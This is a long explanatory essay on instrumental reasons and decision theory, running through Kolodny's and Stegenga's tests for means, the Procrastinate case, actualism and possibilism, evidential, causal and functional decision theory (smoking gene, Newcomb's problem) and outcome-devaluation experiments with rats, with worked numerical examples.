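An action passes Niko Kolodny's test if there is some chance that it would help to bring about the end. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, objects that requiring only a positive chance of the end is far too weak. A man who drinks a lot of whiskey and ends the evening in a barfight will probably still live past midnight, but the fight isn't a means to his survival. Kolodny can reply that the fight doesn't help him survive. Stegenga thinks this reply depends entirely on the obscure idea of "helping to bring about". Drug 2 does help to bring about the relief, so it is also a problem for a test of this kind unless the test has a further clause.

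Another of Bedke's objections concerns how strong each reason is. A rogue state has launched a nuclear missile, and the defenders have already fired one interceptor with a 0.5 chance of stopping it. They can now either fire a second interceptor or use an electromagnetic pulse, but not both. The second interceptor also has a 0.5 chance of hitting if the first one misses, so it raises the overall chance of stopping the missile to 0.75. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the missile before the first interceptor arrives, so it raises the overall chance to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

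The second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance of stopping the missile, because it matters only if the first one misses. The pulse has a 0.4 chance. If the strength of a reason depended on the chance that the action itself helps, the defenders would have more reason to use the pulse, even though the missile would then be more likely to get through. Bedke concludes that the strength of a reason depends on the overall chance of success. He allows that Kolodny may mean "help" broadly enough to avoid this result.

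A second measure is probability raising, the chance of the end given the action minus its chance beforehand:

P(E | M) − P(E)

This increase in probability is zero for superfluous means. A brilliant student who would do well in an exam anyway gains nothing from studying. But Kolodny points out an odd consequence: the more likely people are to do something, the less reason they have to do it. Suppose Dispatch has a 0.9 chance of writing the review if he accepts and no chance if he declines. If he is 50% likely to accept, the chance of a review beforehand is 0.45, and accepting raises it by 0.45. If he is 95% likely to accept, the chance beforehand is 0.855, and accepting raises it by only 0.045. But he doesn't have less reason to accept just because everyone expects him to.

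Stegenga proposes the likelihood ratio instead:

LR = P(M | E) / P(M | not E)

The measure compares how common the action is among people who achieve the end with how common it is among people who don't. If 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, and 60% of people who don't lose weight have, the ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that a reason for the end gives some reason for the means, and a higher ratio means it gives more. So on these figures, wanting to lose weight gives someone a moderate reason to exercise.

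In the lottery example, Stegenga supposes that 0.1% of rich people got their money by winning the lottery, while 30% of people who aren't rich have bought tickets. The ratio is 0.001/0.3, or about 0.0033, and he concludes that wanting to be rich is no reason to buy a ticket. Under Kolodny's test it is a reason, because a ticket gives the buyer some chance of winning a lot of money.

However, the lottery figures don't match the formula. The numerator should be the share of rich people who have bought a ticket, but 0.1% is the share who won. If the other rich people buy tickets as often as everyone else, then 30.07% of rich people have bought one (0.1% + 0.3 × 99.9%), and the ratio is about 1.002. Buying a ticket makes someone very slightly more likely to get rich, so it too is a means on Stegenga's measure, though a very weak one.

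More careful figures wouldn't give him the answer he wants, as long as some tickets win and buying one has no other connection with wealth. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new information, implies that

odds of E given M = LR × odds of E beforehand

So the likelihood ratio is above 1 exactly when the action raises the probability of the end. Using the ratio instead of the increase in probability can change how much reason the end gives for the means, but not whether it gives any.

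The ratio doesn't avoid Kolodny's objection either. Stegenga argues that it does, because the probability of the action cancels out of the formula, but the formula still contains the probability of the end, which depends on how likely the action is. Dispatch's ratio is 11 if he is 50% likely to accept, but only about 1.5 if he is 95% likely to.

The ratio also doesn't show how much an action would achieve. If 20% of people who want to lose weight succeed, Stegenga's exercise figures imply that 25% of those who exercise succeed and about 11% of those who don't. If only one person in a thousand succeeds, the ratio is still 1.3, but only about 0.13% of those who exercise succeed. Someone deciding whether to exercise would want to know the chance of success with and without it, and whether exercise causes the difference, since people who exercise may differ in other ways.

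Bedke measures each action against the worst one available. Suppose I want to finish a paper, and my chance of doing so is 0.9 if I stay at home, 0.5 if I go to the park and 0.1 if I go to the cinema. On a positive-chance test, going to the cinema would be a weak means to finishing the paper, even though it is my worst option for finishing. Bedke's measure subtracts 0.1 from each figure, which gives 0.8 for staying at home, 0.4 for the park and 0 for the cinema, so going to the cinema is not a means at all. The gaps between the actions stay the same, so the baseline affects which actions we call means but not which action is best for finishing the paper.

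### Accepting compared with declining

None of these measures takes account of what the professors give up by accepting. Suppose that a written review is worth 10. If the professor declines, the editor finds a less suitable reviewer, which is worth 6. If he accepts and never writes the review, that is worth 0. Let p be his chance of writing it after accepting:

EU(accept) = 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

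EU(decline) = 6

Dispatch has a 0.9 chance of writing the review, so accepting is worth 9 to him and he should accept. Procrastinate has a 0.1 chance, so accepting is worth only 1 and he should decline. Either professor would be indifferent if his chance of writing it were 0.6.

| Measure | Dispatch | Procrastinate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing the review after accepting | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rise in that chance from accepting | 0.45 | 0.05 |
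| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 2.1 |
| Expected utility of accepting minus that of declining | 3 | −5 |

The second and third rows assume that each professor has a 50% chance of accepting. The first three measures give Procrastinate some reason to accept, though less than they give Dispatch. Only the last shows that he would do better to decline, because it alone includes the other reviewer.

The same kind of comparison deals with the other three difficulties. If the job in Alaska is worth 10 and the flight itself −12, flying there is worth −2, staying at home 0 and going by ship 10. If Kenny's full display is worth 10 and bread alone is worth 3, an ordinary loaf followed by a cake beats a giant loaf, because only the final display counts and being a loaf adds no value of its own. The patient gets the same relief with or without Drug 2, so even a tiny drawback makes giving it worse than withholding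 it. As for the lottery, a £2 ticket with one chance in ten million of winning £5 million returns 50p on average, so a buyer who cares only about the average return should keep the £2.

Expected utility therefore removes all four difficulties for someone who only needs to choose, if they can list their options and estimate the probabilities. They don't have to decide whether there is a tiny reason to kill the aunt, because her death outweighs a bus ride in any sensible set of utilities.

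People who believe in separate reasons think the total leaves something out. For Dispatch, accepting is better by 3, the difference between 9 and 6. The difference would also be 3 if accepting were worth 3 and declining were worth nothing, but then he would not be giving up a decent review by someone else. On Raz's view, the reasons on each side exist independently, and subtracting one from the other hides this. If the other reviewer fell ill and nobody could take over, declining would be worth 0 and Procrastinate should accept, since a 0.1 chance of a review is better than none. A defender of separate reasons can say that he had this reason to accept all along and that nothing now opposes it. The expected utility calculation also favours accepting, but only after we redo it with the new values.

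Reasons can also leave a choice open. Raz describes having undefeated reasons to spend a spring holiday on a Greek island, to spend it in the American Southwest, and to stay at home and write, though he should do only one of these. Someone using expected utility has to rank the three or count them as exactly equal, whereas someone who thinks in terms of reasons can say that each has enough in its favor without comparing them so precisely.

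### Can Procrastinate do everything he ought to do?

The calculation gave Procrastinate only two options, accepting and declining, and treated his later laziness as outside his control. But nobody will stop him from writing the review. If we list his options as "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", they are worth 10, 0 and 6, and the best one begins with accepting.

Philosophers disagree about which list to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits Holly Smith with introducing the original version of the case in 1978, as Holly Goldman. In it, a professor can agree to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else's mediocre comments will lead to a second-rate offer, and if the professor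 agrees but doesn't comment, there will be no offer. Possibilists say the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions available. Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because what would actually happen after declining is better than what would happen after agreeing.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write the review, since that is the best thing he can do. He can't do both, which seems to refute their view. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they answer that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason for declining would not hold, and he would have done nothing wrong by accepting.

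Benjamin Kiesewetter, who defends the necessary means principle, finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that if you believe you ought to do something, all things considered, you are rationally committed to intending to do it. If actualism were true and Procrastinate knew what he ought to do, he would have to intend to accept and also intend to decline, but nobody can rationally intend two things they know to be incompatible.

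White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies with a similar case from John Broome. You ought to see your doctor today, which requires taking the day off work. But you know that if you take the day off, you will sit at home feeling anxious and never go, which would be worse than going to work. White agrees that anyone who ought to see the doctor and also ought to go to work is failing to be fully rational, but he thinks the failure comes earlier, in being unable to bring yourself to see the doctor. That is the only reason you ought to go to work. If you firmly intended to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work, so rationality never requires both intentions at once.

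Kiesewetter has to explain why going to work still seems better than sitting at home. He suggests that you also ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. You can meet this obligation by seeing the doctor, so it doesn't imply that you should go to work. White answers that the obligation follows simply from the fact that you ought to see the doctor. By the same logic, you ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you wear a tinfoil hat. You can do this too by seeing the doctor, but it gives you no reason to wear the hat. Kiesewetter's further obligation therefore doesn't explain why going to work is better than sitting at home.

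White's argument is convincing on this point and is consistent with expected utility, which ranks second-best above worst directly. But expected utility doesn't determine which actions belong on the list. Bedke notes that the list can contain single actions or whole sequences, and leaves open whether one of these lists is the right one for deciding what to do. A reasonable way to choose is to ask what Procrastinate can settle now. If deciding today would make him write the review, then "accept and write" is a real option and p is not 0.1. If it would not, he can accept but can't ensure that he will write the review.

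But he may have other options. Suppose he could promise to pay a friend a large sum if he misses the deadline, and this would raise his chance of writing the review to 0.7. If the worry and the risk of paying are together worth −0.5, accepting is then worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, which is better than declining. In looking for such an option, he takes his laziness into account without assuming that he can't change it.

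### Why wanting an end leads to wanting the means

The expected utility rule specifies which means people should prefer if they value an end, but it doesn't explain why they come to want those means, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel found puzzling. Thirst makes people want to drink, but it can also make someone put a coin in a vending machine. That person needs to know how the machine works, but Nagel thought that adding this knowledge doesn't explain how it combines with thirst to produce the action.

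Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* defends a version of Hume's view that only desire moves people to act, against rationalists, who think that reason has to link wanting an end to being moved to take the means. The rationalist Christine Korsgaard argues that we can imagine a creature that wants something, works out how to get it and is not moved at all to do it. We can even imagine one that consistently feels drawn to things that would prevent it from getting what it wants. If the link between ends and means were just a fact about human psychology, it would only be luck that we are not like these creatures. Rationalists think it is more than luck, because we can see that wanting the end calls for taking the means, and can act because we see it.

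Michael Smith takes a position in between. He agrees with the Humeans that a person who acts must want to take the means, but thinks that practical reason, not the desire for the end, produces this want. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004), he describes instrumental rationality as coherence between what people want for its own sake and what they believe would bring it about. He thinks this is not mainly a requirement on choices, because many beliefs about means concern things the person can't do. For example, a farmer who wants the crops to survive and believes that only rain would save them has reason to want rain, even though the farmer can't make it rain.

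Finlay replies that the supposed gap doesn't exist. Nagel and Korsgaard accept that desiring something involves motivation towards it. But a parent can desire that their children be happy, and "my children are happy" isn't an action anyone can perform, so motivation towards that end can only be motivation towards bringing it about. To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that it would help bring the end about. So being motivated towards an end already includes being motivated towards whatever one believes is a means to it.

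On this account, the vending machine example seems puzzling only because of how Nagel describes the action. Someone putting coins into the machine would usually say they were getting a drink. Described that way, the action is obviously connected to thirst.

People don't act on all their desires, so Finlay needs an account on which motivation can exist without visible action, and he locates it in mental activity. For example, Jason is in love with his brother's wife but never flirts with her or tells anyone. When he gets a job offer abroad, he briefly counts the distance from her as a point against it, then recoils from the thought. Finlay regards counting the distance as a small mental step towards protecting the end, and thinks that someone who took no such steps would not be actively desiring anything.

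Finlay's argument works well against Korsgaard's creature, which wants something but is wholly unmoved by knowing how to get it. If desire includes motivation to take what one believes are the means, the creature doesn't have the desire. But the argument shows only that anyone with the desire has some motivation, which may not be enough to make them act. Procrastinate may want to write the review, think about it often and even clear an evening for it, so he passes Finlay's test. We still want to say that something is wrong with him if he intends to write it and never begins.

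The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely accepted requirement that applies to this case. People are incoherent if they intend an end, believe that they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and don't intend that means. If the review is due tomorrow, and Procrastinate intends to finish it and knows he will do so only if he decides to start tonight, he is incoherent unless he makes that decision.

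Until then, he may be coherent. Raz points out that people can have ends for years without intending any means to them. Someone may plan to retire to the seaside in twenty years, do nothing about it, and drop the idea after ten without ever having been irrational. Similarly, when a book review's deadline is distant, Procrastinate can put off the work on most evenings without being irrational, which may be partly why he never starts.

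Being coherent is also different from having a good reason. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol and believes it is gin. Mixing it with tonic would be coherent for them, just as withholding penicillin was coherent for the brother who believed it was harmful. But the petrol won't give them the drink they want, so on a view that reasons depend on the facts, they have no reason to mix it.

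A coherence requirement doesn't oblige anyone to keep their ends, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. The ruler can restore coherence by intending the murder, by giving up power or by changing the belief. One objection is that this formulation treats all three as equally good, though dropping a well-supported belief just to escape the conflict seems less rational than the other two.

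Humeans and rationalists can both accept that people start with some ends and work out the means. In *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Elijah Millgram argues that people can also reason about the ends. They may discover that two things they want are incompatible once they understand what each involves, and love or friendship can give them reasons to adjust what they want. They can also learn from pleasure which things are worth wanting for their own sake. Millgram later called this kind of learning practical induction, because people generalise from experience of what turns out to be good much as they generalise from other observations.

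Suppose a woman takes up walking only to lose weight and finds that she enjoys it. She now wants to walk whether or not she gets thinner. Someone who thinks that all practical reasoning is about means could say that she always wanted enjoyment and has discovered a new way to get it. On Millgram's view, the enjoyment can instead be evidence that walking is worth doing for its own sake. The two accounts differ in how she would treat a dull walk. If she walks only for the enjoyment, she has no reason to go when she expects another dull walk. If the enjoyment is evidence, she can weigh one dull walk against many good ones, and she might attribute it to the weather.

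## The smoking gene: whether value passes along causes or correlations

Exercise may be correlated with weight loss without causing all of it. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of problem using an imaginary case that *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt, 1986) calls Fisher's smoking gene example. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that genes might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but in the example it is harmless, and a single gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

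Suppose that 20% of people carry the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of everyone else, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. In a group of 1,000 people, the numbers come out like this:

| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 carriers | 160 | 144 | 40 | 36 |
| 800 others | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Everyone | 320 | 160 | 680 | 100 |

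A woman is deciding whether to smoke. She knows these figures but doesn't know whether she has the gene. Smoking would be worth 10 to her and cancer −100.

### Conditioning and intervening

She could condition on each action, which means looking only at how the people who take it fare. Half of the smokers get cancer (160 out of 320), compared with about 14.7% of the non-smokers (100 out of 680).

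Smoking = 10 − 0.50 × 100 = −40

Abstaining = 0 − 0.147 × 100 = −14.7

On this calculation she should abstain.

Or she could ask what smoking would change. The causal graph has an arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, but none between smoking and cancer. If she treats her choice as an intervention, which sets "smoking" from outside, she cuts the arrow from the gene to smoking and leaves the one from the gene to cancer. Her chance of carrying the gene is then 0.2 whether or not she smokes, so her chance of cancer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 in both cases.

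Smoking = 10 − 0.26 × 100 = −16

Abstaining = 0 − 0.26 × 100 = −26

Now she should smoke.

In *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation*, Pearl illustrates the difference with wet ground. If we find the ground wet during a drought, we may conclude that it has rained, but if we watered it ourselves, we have no reason to think so.

Smokers do worse as a group because half of them are carriers, compared with about 6% of non-smokers. Among carriers, smoking is worth −80 on average and abstaining −90. Among everyone else, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10. So smoking is better by 10 whether or not a person has the gene.

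### The case for the evidential rule

In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), P(o | a) in the expected utility formula is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has taken the action. David Lewis summarizes the idea as "You make the news, so make the news you like best" in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he rejects the theory.

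Smoking is better by 10 with or without the gene, but this may not be enough to justify smoking, because arguments of that form can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Conditioning on whether he studies corrects this mistake, because he is more likely to pass if he does. An evidential theorist can therefore ask why we should trust the argument about the gene when we reject the student's.

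The obvious answer is that studying helps cause a pass, whereas smoking doesn't cause the gene. But philosophers disagree about what causation is, and Jeffrey preferred a theory that didn't need it. The evidential rule needs only degrees of belief about what accompanies each action. As Armendt notes, people can get these from repeated observation, or even a hunch, without knowing much about how an action produces its results. The rule also gives sensible answers to most ordinary decisions, since actions that are good evidence of an outcome usually help cause it.

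### The case for the causal rule

Causal decision theory began with a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of an outcome given the action with the probability that the outcome would happen if the agent took the action. An action can be evidence of something good without contributing to it, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act. Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the proposal into a full theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.

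Lewis's version uses "dependency hypotheses", which specify how everything the agent cares about does or doesn't depend on what they do now. The agent works out the value of an action under each hypothesis and averages the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) · u(K and a), summed over all dependency hypotheses K

The woman needs only two hypotheses: she will get cancer whatever she does, with probability 0.26, or she will avoid it whatever she does, with probability 0.74. Smoking is worth 0.26 × (−90) + 0.74 × 10 = −16, and abstaining is worth 0.26 × (−100) = −26, as before. She uses the same probabilities for both options because her choice can't affect which hypothesis is true.

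Lewis also works out when the evidential rule will disagree. Suppose someone can take a small good worth g, and may suffer an evil worth −e that they can't influence. The evidential rule rejects the good whenever

P(evil | take the good) − P(evil | decline it) > g / e

In the smoking case, the left side is 0.353 and the right side is 10/100, or 0.1. The woman would have to abstain even if smoking were worth 35 to her. A weak correlation can be enough when the evil is large compared with the pleasure. If smoking were worth 1 instead of 10, she would have to abstain even if the difference were just over one percentage point. In each case she gives up something she enjoys without lowering her risk of cancer.

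*Egan and Agents* quotes a similar case from the philosopher Huw Price, in which a "pre-migrainous state", rather than a gene, makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. Price takes this to be good news for migraine sufferers who love chocolate, because they would gain nothing by giving it up.

Someone who doesn't know why two things are correlated can also use the causal rule. Stalnaker imagines a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic link explains the correlation. Suppose both theories fit the figures above. If smoking is the cause, his chance of cancer would be 0.50 if he smoked and 0.147 if he abstained. If the gene is responsible, it is 0.26 either way. Averaging the two gives 0.38 for smoking and about 0.204 for abstaining, so smoking is worth −28, abstaining is worth about −20.4, and he should abstain. The causal rule favours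 smoking only if he thinks the chance that it causes cancer is below about 28%. The evidential rule gives −40 for smoking and −14.7 for abstaining however likely he thinks it is that smoking causes cancer, because both theories predict the same statistics.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists think their rule also favours smoking once the agent pays attention to her own mind. Ellery Eells argued that a gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because she might notice the gene's effect as a feeling, such as an itch to smoke.

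Suppose the gene produces a craving, which seven in eight carriers and one in eight non-carriers feel. 90% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of people without it. These figures reproduce the original smoking rates, but once a person knows whether she has the craving, her smoking gives no further information about the gene. A woman who notices the craving has about a 0.61 chance of cancer whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth −50.9 and abstaining −60.9. If she notices no craving, her chance of cancer is about 0.13, so smoking is worth −2.8 and abstaining −12.8. The evidential rule now favours smoking by 10 in both cases, just as the causal rule does.

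This works only if she can detect the craving and the gene affects her behaviour only through it. Lewis replies that many people are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence what they do, or they may not know how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act. If a woman can't tell a craving from ordinary curiosity, lighting a cigarette is still evidence that she has the gene, so the evidential rule still recommends abstaining. Lewis thinks a theory of rational choice should give good advice to such people too. Paul Horwich adds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone may know exactly what she believes and wants but not how these produce her choice.

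Jeffrey tried to meet this difficulty by looking at the agent's beliefs at the end of deliberation instead of the beginning. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how deliberation might supply the missing information. When the woman notices that she is leaning towards smoking, she learns something about the gene. She revises her chance of cancer, evaluates both actions again and may lean a different way. If she continues until she can learn nothing more from her leanings, the choice itself gives her no further evidence. The two theories agree more often in Huttegger's models than in earlier ones, but they still conflict when agents expect not to be fully effective.

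Even where the defence succeeds, it reaches the answer in an odd way. The woman knew from the start that smoking was harmless, and under the causal rule that fact is enough to permit smoking. Under the evidential rule, she must first examine her feelings.

### Newcomb's problem

The evidential rule looks better in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditioning on each choice gives:

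One box = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The causal rule recommends taking both boxes, because the million is either there or it isn't, and taking the second box adds $1,000 in either case. But players who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take one box nearly always leave with a million. People who favor taking one box cite this difference as an objection to the causal rule.

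Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that people who take both boxes never had the option of a million. By the time they chose, their opaque boxes were empty, because the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. He hoped to show that any theory of rationality would have to accept this excuse, since a predictor could always reward whatever the theory called irrational. But he found that this fails for the evidential rule. Suppose a predictor convincingly promises a million to anyone who makes the choice the evidential rule rejects. The promise makes that choice such good news that the rule now recommends it, so the predictor can't reward a choice the rule calls irrational. Lewis concludes that the argument is a standoff in which each side can consistently keep its view.

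The appeal to riches has another weakness. In the smoking example, people who abstain also do better on average than people who smoke (−14.7 versus −40). Yet *Realistic Newcomb Problems* points out that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong choice there. So the fact that people who act a certain way do better is not always a reason to act that way.

### Counting the effects of a decision procedure

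Yudkowsky and Soares think the two cases differ, and that a rational person should smoke but take only one box. They argue that someone who follows the causal rule would sign a binding promise to take one box if they could do so before the predictor makes the prediction, because signing would make the million much more likely to be there. The same person would not sign a promise to give up smoking, because they would lose the pleasure without lowering their chance of cancer.

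The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can say it is rational to train oneself beforehand to take one box, but still irrational to take one box once the money is in place. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange for a theory of rationality to advise people to stop following it.

Their alternative, functional decision theory, treats a decision as the answer to a calculation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of how the player thinks will tend to reach the same answer as the player. A player using the theory therefore evaluates an option by intervening on the result of her decision procedure, not just on the physical act. In the graph, one arrow runs from that result to the act and another to the prediction. Changing the result to "one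 box" changes both, so the opaque box is probably full. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from the woman's decision procedure to the gene, so her chance of cancer stays at 0.26 and she smokes.

Suppose 1,000 new people, with the usual number of carriers, all choose by the same rule using the figures above, and then all play Newcomb's game. Their average results would be:

| Rule | Smoking gene | Newcomb's problem |
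|---|---|---|
| Evidential, without the tickle defence | Abstain: −26 | One box: $990,000 |
| Causal | Smoke: −16 | Both boxes: $11,000 |
| Functional | Smoke: −16 | One box: $990,000 |

An evidential theorist could object that people who know they are choosing by a rule shouldn't rely on statistics about people who followed their cravings. This is a form of the tickle defence, and if it works, the evidential rule also scores −16 in the smoking case. A causal theorist could object that the Newcomb column only shows which rule a predictor will reward. A predictor could just as well make people rich for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would think that a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes players will take, not to how they decide, and that anyone can take one box.

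It is harder to say what depends on a decision procedure. Researchers have established methods for working out causes from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has an equivalent method for their broader kind of dependence. The agent has to consider what would be different if a fixed calculation had another result, which is much like asking what the world would be like if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. The answer may seem clear for an exact copy of the agent, but when a predictor relies on a few rough signs of character, it is far from clear how much of the prediction should change along with the decision.

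### The same values, different preferences

Cancer is just as bad, and smoking just as enjoyable, under each of these theories. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, describes evidential and causal theorists as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", and not about value. He proves that both theories can rest on the same general conditions for preferences and beliefs. They differ in what it means to suppose that one acts. The evidential theorist treats the action as a newly learned fact, while the causal theorist considers what the action would bring about.

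The woman's utilities and the statistics therefore don't settle whether she should prefer to smoke. Even with the causal graph, she has to decide which connections between her action and the outcomes should count. For an ordinary choice, that decision makes no difference, because the action is related to the outcomes only through its effects.

Which rule she follows matters a lot to someone trying to infer her values. Suppose an observer knows that she abstains, accepts the figures, believes smoking is harmless and values cancer at −100, but doesn't know how much she would enjoy smoking. If she follows the causal rule, smoking can't be worth more than 0 to her. If she follows the evidential rule and notices no craving, it could be worth as much as 35.

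## Rats and spoiled food: preferences that follow their reason and preferences that outlive it

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and soon the rat is pressing steadily. It seems to act for the same kind of reason as the brother with the penicillin, who wanted an outcome and believed his action would bring it about. But for much of the twentieth century, psychologists preferred a simpler explanation. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pressing a lever or pulling a string. The cats clawed and bit at everything until something worked, and over many trials they escaped faster. According to *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017), Thorndike concluded that a good result strengthens the connection between a situation and an action, but that the animal learns nothing about the result itself. On this view, the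 sight of the lever makes the rat press, without any expectation of food.

Edward Tolman disagreed. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran through a maze nine times to reach bran mash. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they like less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and even more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds, as if they had been expecting something better. Blaisdell notes that in experiments of this kind the rats meet the new food in the maze, so it could change their running directly, without any expectation. A better test would make the food less valuable without changing the rat's experience of the lever.

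### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson published such a test in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, one group ate pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them feel ill. After several rounds of this, they ate far fewer pellets. A comparison group had pellets and illness too, but not together.
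3. All the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and the experimenters measured how much they pressed.

The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the comparison group. Psychologists call this an outcome devaluation experiment, because the experimenters lower the value of an outcome and then check whether the action changes.

The illness has to happen away from the lever, or the rats might come to associate the lever with feeling sick. The comparison group shows that illness alone doesn't reduce pressing. Most importantly, the lever delivers no pellets in the final test. If it did, a rat could press, taste something nasty and press less next time, which Thorndike's theory also predicts. Because no rat has ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked, a rat can only press less by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets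 and that pellets are now bad.

This is the expected utility calculation again. Suppose the rat believes each press has a 0.1 chance of producing a pellet, a pellet is worth 10, and the effort of pressing has a value of −0.2. A press is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the illness lowers the value of a pellet to −5 but doesn't change the rat's belief about the lever, a press is worth 0.1 × (−5) − 0.2 = −0.7.

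Feeling generally unwell or losing interest in food could also make a rat less active. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla controlled for this by training each rat to perform two actions for different foods, such as pressing a lever for sugar solution and pulling a chain for pellets. After Colwill and Rescorla made one of the foods unpleasant, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it and carried on with the other action.

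Later experiments often use each rat as its own comparison in this way. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats went through five two-day cycles. On one day they had one food for 15 minutes, followed by lithium chloride, and on the other day they had the other food for 15 minutes, followed by harmless salt water. Experimenters can also devalue a food without making the rats ill. Balleine and Dickinson let rats drink as much as they liked of one of two flavoured solutions for an hour, and the rats then pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour.

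### Breaking the link between lever and food

Experimenters can also change what the lever does without changing the food. Colwill and Rescorla (1986) again trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, but then also began to deliver one of the foods without requiring either action. The rats cut back on the action that produced that food but performed the other as often as before.

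What matters here is how much pressing improves the rat's chance of food:

EU(press) − EU(wait) = [P(food | press) − P(food | wait)] × u(food) − effort

The formula is the product from the penicillin example, with a term added for the effort of pressing. Spoiling the food lowers u(food), while giving the rat free food raises P(food | wait). If pellets are equally likely whether or not the rat presses, the bracketed difference is zero and pressing is wasted effort, however much the rat likes pellets.

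Tests with free food are not conclusive, because a rat that gets a lot of food may also tire of it and so value it less. A stricter test is to cancel food whenever the animal performs the action, so that it gets fed only if it refrains. Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails this test. Holland (1979) sounded a tone before delivering food, but withheld the food if the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to approach the tray even though this lost them food. Blaisdell classes this as a Pavlovian response, meaning that a signal for food triggers it regardless of what it achieves.

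### Tasting the food again

A rat that learned to press a lever for food while hungry usually doesn't press less once it is full, even though the food is now less enjoyable. *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) explains this by proposing that hunger doesn't directly change the value the rat gives to the food it earns. The rat has to eat that food while full to discover that it enjoys it less, which Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning.

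Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats one session of pressing a lever for sucrose, then made them ill with one injection of lithium chloride. In a later test, only the rats that had tasted sucrose again since the illness pressed less. It seems the illness had left the rats ready to find sucrose disgusting, but they didn't know this until they tasted it again.

Rescorla then reported that rats pressed the lever less after a single illness, without a second taste of the food. Balleine and colleagues noticed that rats in their own boxes had to push open a panel to reach the food, while Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last thing his rats did before going to the food. After an illness, the rats in Balleine's boxes pushed the panel less without a second taste, but they went on pressing the lever. Perhaps a change in the food's value immediately affects actions close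 to the food but not earlier ones.

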